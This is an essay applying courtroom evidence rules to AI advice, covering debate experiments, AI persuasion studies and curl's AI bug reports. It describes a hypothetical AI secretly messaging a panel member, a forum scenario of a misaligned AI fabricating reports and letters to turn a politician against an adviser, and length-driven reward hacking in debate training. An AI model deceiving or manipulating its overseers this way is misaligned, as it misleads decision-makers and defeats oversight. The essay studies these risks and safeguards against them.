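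On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance the rule. The changes to the draft were large enough to require a second round of public comment, and the committee chose not to ask for one yet. The judge who chairs the Standing Committee had suggested that specialists in AI and law examine the draft first. The Standing Committee received the revised text in June for information only, and the draft stayed with the advisory committee for further study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

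### Is it too early for a rule?

The committee has been just as hesitant about fake recordings. At present, a party who offers a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognises the scene is often enough. Under a draft addition to Rule 901, someone who called the video an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe the claim. The party offering the video would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The first step resembles the one in *Zolin* because it prevents an inquiry based on a bare accusation.

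The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, asked all federal trial judges whether they had met such a challenge. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had. One member of the committee argued that it should wait for real examples, and that knowingly offering a fake is already a crime. Furman's committee decided to perfect the draft and keep it in reserve. But the survey counted only challenges, so a forgery good enough to deceive the other side's lawyers would not have appeared in the figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports a warning from OpenAI, one of the companies best placed to know how good such forgeries can be.

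The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026, which LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes as a chance to decide whether either draft was needed. It doesn't seem to have brought Rule 707 any closer to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slowness of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin's article treats the federal proposal as dead. He looks to the hearsay rule instead, though the committee had set that rule aside because an AI process can't be cross-examined.

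Ontario has been less hesitant. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's draft civil rules would cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the text was due in November. An American federal judge who doubts the officer's facial recognition match still has to work with rules written for human experts and simpler machines.

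## Which court rules could protect people from an AI system's arguments?

AI systems can produce arguments as well as evidence such as facial recognition matches. In text conversations, the best of them are now more persuasive than champion debaters. Anyone who takes advice from such a system has to decide how much of its argument to hear, just as a judge decides how much a jury may hear.

### Why people might need protection

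In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

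The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, an AI system also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways to close the gap. First, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, the AI led these debaters by 4.1 points.

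The second approach was to slow the AI down and shorten its messages. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The constrained version took about 92 seconds and averaged 55 words a message, against a target of 51. Its lead over the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

The constrained version probably lost its lead because it made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, those who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as effective as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

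The experiments support limiting what an AI system may say less strongly than they seem to, because they measured persuasion, not truth. Most policy questions have no established correct answer, so nobody can tell whether people who talked to the constrained version ended up with better opinions. The 25 claims that disappeared may have included useful information. People rated the constrained version's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, by about 12 points out of 100 in each case. The experiment also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

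Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline does little to protect someone who has to make a decision the same day they hear the AI's arguments.

### Borrowing the rules of evidence

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate for supervising AI systems that know more than we do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which is right. The researchers hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

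The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe noticed that courts already run high-stakes debates like this, with a human deciding the facts. He proposed borrowing from evidence law, either by training AI debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the human judge saw them, roughly as a trial judge does for a jury. Training could go further than court rules do, because a lawyer who obeys the rules may still look for ways around them.

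O'Keefe trusted the rules because they had evolved over long experience with high-stakes arguments, and so should contain lessons about which arguments mislead people. A commenter asked why anyone should think they had evolved towards truth. They might have come to serve the legal system's other purposes, and the people who changed them might have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions.

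O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated goal, and that exceptions such as lawyer-client privilege are few and courts interpret them narrowly. This fairly answers the first half of the objection, at least for accuracy rules, but not the second, because a rule intended to help find the truth can fail to do so. The judges who decided to trust excited witnesses were also trying to find the truth, but psychology has given their decision little support. Before borrowing a rule, we should therefore ask whether its purpose applies to AI advice and whether any evidence suggests it would work.

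### Hearing one side alone

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can often question it. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. In most consultancy experiments, the researchers choose the AI system's side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

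The early results favoured debate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read, while human debaters could quote from the text. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Many of the mistakes after a consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without help. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the AI systems were far weaker than today's and debate may have helped mostly by revealing hidden quotations.

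*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) instead compares how strongly a judge believed an adviser arguing for the truth with how strongly it believed the same adviser arguing for a falsehood. On the paper's scale, 0 means the adviser gains nothing by telling the truth, and 2 means the judge always believes the truth and never a falsehood.

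| What the judge hears | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One argument from one side | 1.23 |
| A conversation with one adviser | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

In this test, the judge did much worse when it could question the adviser, even though cross-examination is supposed to expose a bad witness. The judge was a small AI model and the test used only 100 school maths questions, so this is weak evidence about people. But it is a reason not to assume that people are safe with a lone adviser just because they can question it.

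In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had human judges assess factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from the AI. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy, with a single AI adviser, left it roughly unchanged at 60.0 per cent. An adviser arguing for the wrong answer misled about half of the judges who had initially been right, and one arguing for the right answer corrected three-quarters of those who had been wrong.

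The comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy, because few people would keep an adviser who was wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges ended up right in 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, and in 37 per cent when it didn't. If judges always reacted in this way, their accuracy would depend on the adviser as follows:

| How often the lone adviser is right | How often the judge is right |
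|---|---|
| 50% | 61% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% |

A lone adviser who is right more than about 70 per cent of the time would therefore be more accurate than debate on these questions. Many AI systems are at least that reliable on ordinary factual questions. The case for hearing a second side is strongest when the adviser may be wrong and stands to gain from being believed, since an adviser with a good record can still mislead on an important question.

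The newest experiment with people also supports debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve after a consultancy (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). The gain from debate is probably exaggerated, because that group happened to start below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But the debate group still finished about nine points ahead, close to the ten-point gap Rahman and colleagues found.

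Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. When researchers gave the judges no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. People who find AI arguments hard to follow therefore can't safely rely on whatever model is available to judge them.

### A plan for the power grid

In an invented case, a company that runs a regional power grid has asked a panel of five people to decide whether to adopt an AI system's plan. Engineers currently decide when to switch lines on and off and when to charge the grid's large batteries. The AI system would take over both tasks, and it predicts that this would reduce blackouts by a third. Part of the improvement would come from sending more power through two old lines than the engineers now allow.

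The panel's members know more about budgets and regulations than about power lines. The system's developer trained it partly on whether customers accepted its proposals, so it may be good at defending a bad plan. The company could adopt six rules modelled on those used in court.

### No private conversations

One evening at home, a panel member, Ruiz, asks the system whether the old lines can carry the extra power. It tells her that similar lines in Norway have done so safely for ten years. This is true, but Norway is colder, and lines can carry more power in cold weather. One of the company's engineers would have pointed this out if he had seen the conversation.

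Court rules ban ex parte contact because people can't correct what they haven't seen, and that reason applies fully here. Ruiz should ask her question in a channel that the other members and the engineers can read, or send them a copy afterwards.

The best evidence for this rule comes from the consultancy experiments, where people heard one side with nobody to answer it. Conversation may also add to the risk. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments with 76,977 people, talking to an AI system was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. But in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which used AI to argue people out of conspiracy theories, a single message tailored to the reader had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full dialogue. Making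 the system submit written documents might therefore reduce its influence only a little, and letting an engineer read those documents matters more.

Ruiz can probably keep using an AI assistant for her email. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that an assistant that quietly promoted a political position for eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Views on a technical plan may be easier to shift than political ones, but a rule against all contact with AI would be hard to enforce and would probably benefit the company little.

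### A limit on length

Courts set page limits to save time and to stop one side from overwhelming the other with material. The second purpose matters more with an AI system, which can write much faster than an engineer can read.

The constrained version in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a limit would reduce the system's power to persuade. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained an AI model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a word limit, the criticisms grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining some points clearly.

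A mild limit may not make an AI less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues told their AI to be brief, it used about half as many words, and they found no loss of persuasiveness, though their experiment could have detected only a large one. The AI still made about two-thirds as many factual claims as it did without the instruction, whereas the version that lost its lead over the debaters made only a third as many.

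A strict limit would help the panel most if its members used the time they saved to check the system's claims. Suppose one claim in five is false and the panel has time to check 12. If the system makes 12 claims, the panel will find all the false ones. If it makes 37, about seven will be false, and the panel will miss about five.

The drawback of limiting length is that a sound plan may need a long explanation, because a power grid is complicated. The company could limit the case that the panel reads to a few pages and let the system give the engineers as much data as they want. The system would still choose what went into those pages, so the company would need other rules as well.

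### Sources that somebody can check

The panel could also refuse to consider any factual claim unless the system identifies its source. For its claim about the Norwegian lines, the system would have to supply the operator's records or name someone at the operator whom the engineers could call. This follows from two of the reasons for the hearsay rule, that the other side should be able to test the original source and that each party should produce the best evidence it reasonably can.

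Such a rule seems necessary because people can't reliably spot an AI system's false claims unaided. Asking the system for more facts may make its claims less accurate. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence. Only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

But a list of sources doesn't protect people who don't read them. The advisers in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had reference material to cite, and those arguing for the wrong answer still misled about half of the judges who had started with the right one. Somebody at the company has to open the Norwegian records and notice the temperatures.

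The rule also might not make the system less persuasive. In the 2025 study, telling a model to make up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. If false claims add nothing, an adviser can rely on true ones that favour its side. The claim about Norway would pass any test of accuracy, so the rule would help only if the source revealed what the system had left out.

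### Removing emotional appeals

The system's proposal begins with the story of a woman who died in last winter's blackout when her breathing machine lost power. A court might stop a lawyer from telling this story because it could sway the jury more than its value as evidence justifies. O'Keefe's mediator would presumably delete it before the panel read the proposal. The same concern applies to the panel to some extent, because members thinking about the woman may accept weaker proof that the old lines are safe.

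The experiments suggest that deleting the story would do little to protect the panel. In the 2025 study, a model instructed to provide information was more persuasive than one instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Costello and colleagues removed one feature at a time from their AI's conversations, and only removing the facts and reasoning clearly made the AI less persuasive. The full version reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points out of 100, while the version without facts, which relied much more on stories and empathy, reduced it by 3.8.

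These results come from text conversations about politics and conspiracy theories. A video of the dead woman speaking, like the one of Christopher Pelkey in Arizona, might have a larger effect. The story is also partly relevant, because the panel ought to know that blackouts kill people. A mediator could replace the story with the number of customers who depend on medical equipment at home, as a court might replace a colour photograph with a diagram. That would have almost no downside, but the company shouldn't expect it to help much.

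### An opposing advocate

The company could pay for a second AI system, preferably from another developer, to look for faults in the plan. Courts rely on an opponent's reply because a judge or juror can't check every step of a long argument alone. The panel can't either, and a second system that knew about power lines would quickly notice the difference in temperature.

Of the six rules, this one has the most direct evidence, since both recent experiments with people found that judges did better after hearing two sides. But the critic has to be good enough. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one AI model propose its own answer to a programming or logic problem, while another copy of the model said whether it agreed. This avoided unfairly making an adviser defend an answer it would never have chosen. The critic helped a weaker AI judge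 in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it.

The panel should therefore find out beforehand how well the second system detects faults, perhaps by giving it old plans whose faults the engineers already know. The hearing may not need to be long, because Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit and that further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt.

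Ruiz and her colleagues should probably also write down their votes before they start talking. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate answers of several people who had read a debate, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion after reading the debate did not improve accuracy.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that even in an honest debate, an AI system can often win in several ways and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. Suppose that everything the first system says about the plan is accurate, but all its examples involve batteries from one manufacturer. The panel may judge the plan correctly but then buy that manufacturer's batteries when others would be better. In the paper's model, a debater may be able to convey more extra information this way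 over more rounds, which is another reason to keep the exchange short. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for patterns across several rounds as well as for errors in single statements.

### Refusing advice that breaks the rules

The night before the vote, the system sends Ruiz a private message saying that a transformer supplying a hospital is about to fail and that the plan would reduce its load. She tells the engineers, who inspect the transformer and find that the warning is correct.

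Courts suppress illegally obtained evidence mainly to remove the reward for breaking the law. By the same reasoning, the panel should give the message no weight when it votes, however useful it is. But ignoring the warning altogether would put patients at risk, so the company can repair the transformer at once and then decide on the plan as though the hospital's supply had never been in danger. If the transformer does affect the case for the plan, the engineers can report on it to the whole panel, and the second system can respond. This resembles the exception for evidence that the police could have obtained from an independent source.

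Deterrence works only if the rule-breaker's behaviour depends on the reward for breaking the rule. A police officer whose evidence courts keep excluding may change how he searches, but an AI system whose training has finished may go on sending private messages whatever the panel does. Its developer is more likely to respond, because if customers reject plans when the system has broken their rules, the developer has a commercial reason to train it to obey those rules.

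Nobody seems to have tested whether refusing an AI system's advice has this effect. The closest evidence is Kenton and colleagues' word limit, which they successfully enforced by reducing the critic's reward whenever it wrote too much. But a computer can count every word, whereas a private message may never be discovered. In the earlier example of illegal searches, suppression deterred the officer only when it was nearly certain. A developer who penalised only the messages that customers reported might end up with a system that was better at choosing people who wouldn't report them.

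The panel therefore can't rely on refusal alone and depends on members like Ruiz to come forward. It should also ask the developer why the system warned only her when it could have warned the engineers.

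## Where does the comparison with courts break down?

Most of the grid company's rules need somebody to apply them. If an engineer reads the AI system's messages first and removes the misleading ones, the system only has to get a bad claim past the engineer rather than the whole panel.

### Persuadable screeners

Courts have this problem in a milder form. A judge has usually practised as a lawyer, so she knows the tricks of the lawyers appearing before her, and each of them faces an opponent of roughly similar ability. The screening failed in the Collins trial, where the arithmetic was beyond almost everybody in the room. A separate filter team protects the decision-maker from the material, but its members are no harder to fool than anyone else. AI systems already change people's minds more than champion debaters can, and an engineer reading outside her own speciality may have little defence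 against them.

The company could use a second AI system as the screener. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how AI models respond to legal argument. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed, and had four AI models write short arguments for both sides. Then 20 versions of AI judges decided the cases after reading one argument for each side. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the quality of the advocacy.

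The stronger advocate actually won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63 and more than 90 per cent. Some of this is healthy, because a better advocate may raise a good point that the other one missed. In a further test, a model that had seen the real lawyers' arguments beat an identical copy that hadn't in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But swapping the order of the two arguments, which has nothing to do with the merits, also reversed between 11 and 58 per cent of the decisions. (Some would have changed anyway, since these models don't always give the same answer twice.)

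Suttle and Lillis also asked the AI judges to decide each case with no arguments at all, and then showed them one argument for the other side. Here are four of the 20:

| AI judge | Decisions that changed when the two arguments swapped places | Decisions that changed after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24% | 74% |
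| GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% |

When GPT-5 nano was given arguments from both sides, its decisions were close to random, so a better advocate gained little and the model looked like the most independent judge. Yet almost any single argument could persuade it. This matters for screening because a screener usually reads a message before anybody has answered it. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way in 55 per cent of cases when the prompt included its own earlier decision, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to a tendency to agree with the user.

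These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be steadier. The study also had no human judges, so it can't show that people would do better. When two law graduates compared pairs of the arguments, they agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100 of 180 comparisons, little better than chance.

The best reply is to give screeners tasks that don't require them to judge arguments. However clever a message is, a clerk can count its words, check that the engineers received a copy, and confirm that a cited record exists. If an AI screener has to judge content, the company can show it the message with a reply, run it again with the two in reverse order, and send the item to a person if the answers differ, though matching answers can still be wrong. The risk that screeners will be persuaded therefore seriously weakens the case for copying Rule 403's balancing test, but hardly affects the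 case for banning private contact or limiting length.

### Influence from outside the room

A judge can control most of what jurors hear about a case because they serve for a few days and she can forbid them to read about it or discuss it at home. Somebody who runs a government department for years can't live under such restrictions.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about AI safety, imagines an AI system that wants a politician to distrust a loyal adviser. The system tells the politician that the adviser is undermining him, and his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. A think tank publishes a report, fabricated by the AI system, claiming that the adviser's recommendations have turned out badly. Angry letters, some of them also fabricated, arrive from constituents about an issue the adviser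 had said to ignore. When the politician asks the system for evidence on the other side, it gives him the worst counterarguments available.

A rule against private messages wouldn't help him much, because most of the influence comes through people he trusts. Suppose he hears the accusation from six sources and thinks each one doubles the odds that it is true. He should multiply the odds by 64 if the sources are independent, but by 2 at most if they all repeat one system's claim.

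AI text has already reached judges through their staff, as in the two faulty federal rulings of 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the rulings misquoted state law and mentioned people who had no part in the case. Nobody seems to have been trying to influence those judges, which makes it more worrying that the errors got through.

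The story of the politician is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that an AI system is better than people at every job they can do remotely, is trying to deceive them, and may have help from other AI systems. In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one reader replied that human technical advisers have always exaggerated the threats in their own fields, and that democracies have survived. The reader expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble, unless decision-makers can no longer understand the issues even with help from advisers who disagree with each other. The post's author answered that a biased human adviser reaches few decision-makers and leaves most of the thinking to them, whereas an AI system may also summarise everything they read.

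The reader is probably right about any system whose mistakes a rival expert can explain. Ordinary opposing advice should then be enough, if the rival is heard and doesn't depend on the same AI system. An official can help by asking where each claim started. The post also recommends against large shared memories that would let copies of one system coordinate across a government.

But the reader's second point is harder to answer. The main danger may be the temptation to defer to a system because it has usually been right, even if it isn't especially persuasive. Page limits and a ban on emotional appeals wouldn't reduce that temptation. The court precedent is therefore a poor guide for an official who uses AI every day, though a much better one for a panel that meets for a week to settle a single question.

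### Warnings without a safe default

If a court excludes so much evidence that nobody can tell what Cole did, the jury must acquit him. The prosecution has the burden of proof, so the law settles in advance who loses when the evidence falls short.

Lawmakers can choose this default, and agencies have sometimes tried to. The US Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule, which Justice O'Connor explained meant that coal miners claiming benefits for lung disease won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1994 because a statute on agency procedure put the burden of proof on whoever was asking for the benefits.

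Courts can live with a default because they are mostly deciding about the past. A warning is about something that may still happen, and ignoring it doesn't stop it from happening. Suppose an AI system tells a county that one of its bridges has a cracked support. There is a 2 per cent chance that this is true, in which case the bridge will collapse at a cost of $10 million unless somebody finds the crack. An inspection costs $20,000 and would certainly find it. The warning also comes with a long argument for replacing the bridge, and there is a 5 per cent chance that reading it will persuade the county to spend $1 million on a replacement it doesn't need. Leaving out the cost of repairs, the choices look like this:

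| What the county does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Refuses to hear the warning | 2% × $10 million = $200,000 |
| Hears the warning and the argument, and inspects the bridge | $20,000 + 5% × $1 million = $70,000 |
| Hears only where the crack is, and inspects the bridge | $20,000 |

Refusing to hear anything has a lower expected loss than hearing everything only if the chance of being misled is above 18 per cent or the chance of a crack is below 0.7 per cent. Refusal becomes more reasonable when less is at stake.

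Some software projects now face this choice constantly. One is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that an AI scanning service run by Anthropic sent it 45 warnings of security flaws in one email on 5 November. The maintainers confirmed five of them, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not problems, and one was completely wrong. If each warning took four hours to assess (an invented figure), the whole batch took 180 hours, or 36 for each confirmed security flaw. Refusing all 45 would then have made sense only if leaving a minor flaw in place does less harm than losing 36 hours of work, and that ignores the value of fixing the bugs. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

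Stenberg doesn't want to refuse AI warnings in general, though some people tell him to. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that pretending a real flaw doesn't exist because AI found it leaves users exposed. Refusing AI warnings would also leave curl with no reports to read, since AI had played some part in all of the hundreds it had received in recent months.

The best reply is to separate a warning from the argument around it, as the county's cheapest option suggests. Stenberg complains that AI reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, but says they often include a good demonstration that triggers the fault. A maintainer can run the demonstration and see what happens without trusting the explanation. An AI system advising a county could likewise report what is wrong, where, and how to check, and give its recommendations later.

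This won't work for a warning that nobody can check in time, such as a prediction that a new tax will cause a recession in five years. The difficulty is smaller for proposals than for warnings, because a panel that refuses to hear an argument for a new plan can usually keep its present arrangements, which are familiar even if they may not be ideal.

### Does an AI system care whether anyone listens?

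Suppressing evidence deters police officers only if they want convictions and find out when they lose one. An AI system may have no preference about whether people take its advice. The copy that sends a message may never learn what happened to it, and the next copy may start with no memory of the first.

Unless an AI system's developer retrains it, refusing to listen to it can change its behaviour only if it has goals that it can't reach without an audience and keeps track of who listens. But such a system also has a reason to conceal whatever gets it ignored. The forum post suggests offering AI systems a deal in which they gain by reporting their own lies, which also requires that they want something people can give them.

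Even deterring the people who use AI can be difficult. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg tried several ways to stop people from sending curl reports that AI had made up. He required them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree, but not well enough.

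Curl then stopped paying for reports of genuine flaws on 1 February 2026. This is quite close to suppression, since it took away the reward. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that the junk had practically disappeared by April. But curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, so ending the payments hadn't deterred people from reporting. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Better AI tools therefore probably explain most of the improvement, and the end of the payments explains rather little of it.

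This difference removes most of the deterrence argument for refusing an AI system's advice, unless someone who can retrain the system learns of the refusal. It doesn't weaken the other arguments. A panel that sets aside a private message because nobody has had a chance to answer it is protecting its own decision, and this works whether or not the refusal affects the system.

### Honest mistakes

An AI system can mislead people without trying to. The one AI warning that curl's maintainers called completely wrong had the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have created the flaw the warning described. There is no reason to suspect bad faith, and the maintainers noticed the error because they knew their own code.

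People who know less about the subject find this much harder. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first two experiments, the adviser was an AI system. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time, or never. The fifth conversation tested how much people still trusted it.

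When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which systems to trust. They went along with a reliable system 67 per cent of the time and with one that had always been wrong 21 per cent of the time. When they didn't see the correct answers, they didn't learn this. The system that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the one that had always been right 38 per cent, a difference that Jones and colleagues don't treat as meaningful. Arguing for the truth made a system more persuasive only when participants were already confident of their own answer.

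The systems in these experiments were told to defend wrong answers, so they weren't making honest mistakes, but the listener's difficulty is the same either way. The questions were also chosen to be hard, and people may do better on subjects they know.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if AI becomes far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, we will lose some of our justification for believing anything because of an argument. Suppose an AI system can make a convincing case for 95 out of 100 true claims and 90 out of 100 false ones. A listener who finds its case convincing should then multiply the odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, 95/90 or about 1.06, which barely changes them. A listener who can check each step of the argument is in a better position.

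Rules aimed at cheating don't help with an honest but mistaken AI system, which may send every message openly, cite real sources and stay within the word limit. But courts do have rules that cover honest error. The hearsay rule is partly about witnesses who saw or remembered something badly, and under *Daubert*, judges consider how often a technique goes wrong. The equivalent for AI advice is to test the system on old questions from the same field whose answers are known, and to show the results to the people who will hear its advice. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that such feedback makes a large difference.

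Nobody can run this test on questions that have no agreed answers, such as how to weigh the interests of future generations. A developer might train a system on philosophers' ratings of its arguments, but that would reward whatever convinces philosophers, whether or not it is right. A second AI system trained in the same way might share the first one's mistakes and so miss them. The law of evidence is of very little help with such questions.

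### Rules that silence critics

In 1735 the printer John Peter Zenger stood trial in New York for publishing attacks on the colony's governor. His lawyer offered to prove that the attacks were true, but the chief justice, whom the governor had appointed, refused to hear the proof because truth was no defence to seditious libel. The jury acquitted Zenger anyway. The law had made the truth irrelevant rather than excluding relevant evidence, but that distinction made no difference to anyone who wanted to criticise the governor.

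County officials could treat an AI system much the same way. If they had skipped bridge inspections for years to save money, they might forbid the system to discuss past spending and call this a rule against irrelevant material. Honest officials can do harm too. Those who stop reading the system's warnings about bridges after several false alarms won't notice if it later improves.

Courts have some protection against self-serving exclusions. Lawyers argue about exclusion on the record, judges usually rule in public, and a higher court can review the decision. The judge also has no stake in the verdict. A company or government that restricts its own AI adviser may write the rules, apply them and benefit from them without outside scrutiny. This seriously weakens the precedent, and anyone who follows it in excluding information should also adopt the courts' safeguards.

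The first safeguard is an appeal. The county could keep a copy of every message it excludes and let an outside engineer reverse the decision. An employee or a member of the public could bring the appeal, but the AI system shouldn't argue its own, since that would give it another person to persuade. The engineer could also read a random sample of the excluded messages. If ten of 500 contained important true warnings, a sample of 50 would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 would have about a nine-in-ten chance.

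Published reasons let other people notice a bad exclusion. Under curl's policy, a person acknowledges each report, and the security team explains any rejection. Since 26 October 2026 the project has also asked people to submit less serious reports in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that an overwhelming number of reports forced this change. He therefore wasn't trying to prevent abuse, but the change should make a wrongly dismissed report easier to spot. The most serious reports stay private. Other organisations would also have secrets to protect, and could publish a short summary of their reasons or show the full reasons to an outside reviewer.

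Expiry dates matter because AI systems change quickly. If curl had permanently banned AI-assisted reports in January 2026, when it was overwhelmed by junk reports, the ban would have been out of date by April. By then 15 or 16 per cent of reports identified real security flaws, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. By October the ban would have excluded every report. A six-month ban would have lapsed in July unless someone had found a reason to renew it.

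Each renewal also gives a persuasive system another chance to convince people to drop the rule. Those deciding whether to renew it should therefore rely on a fresh sample of what the rule kept out, and on how much of it turned out to be true, without inviting the system to argue.
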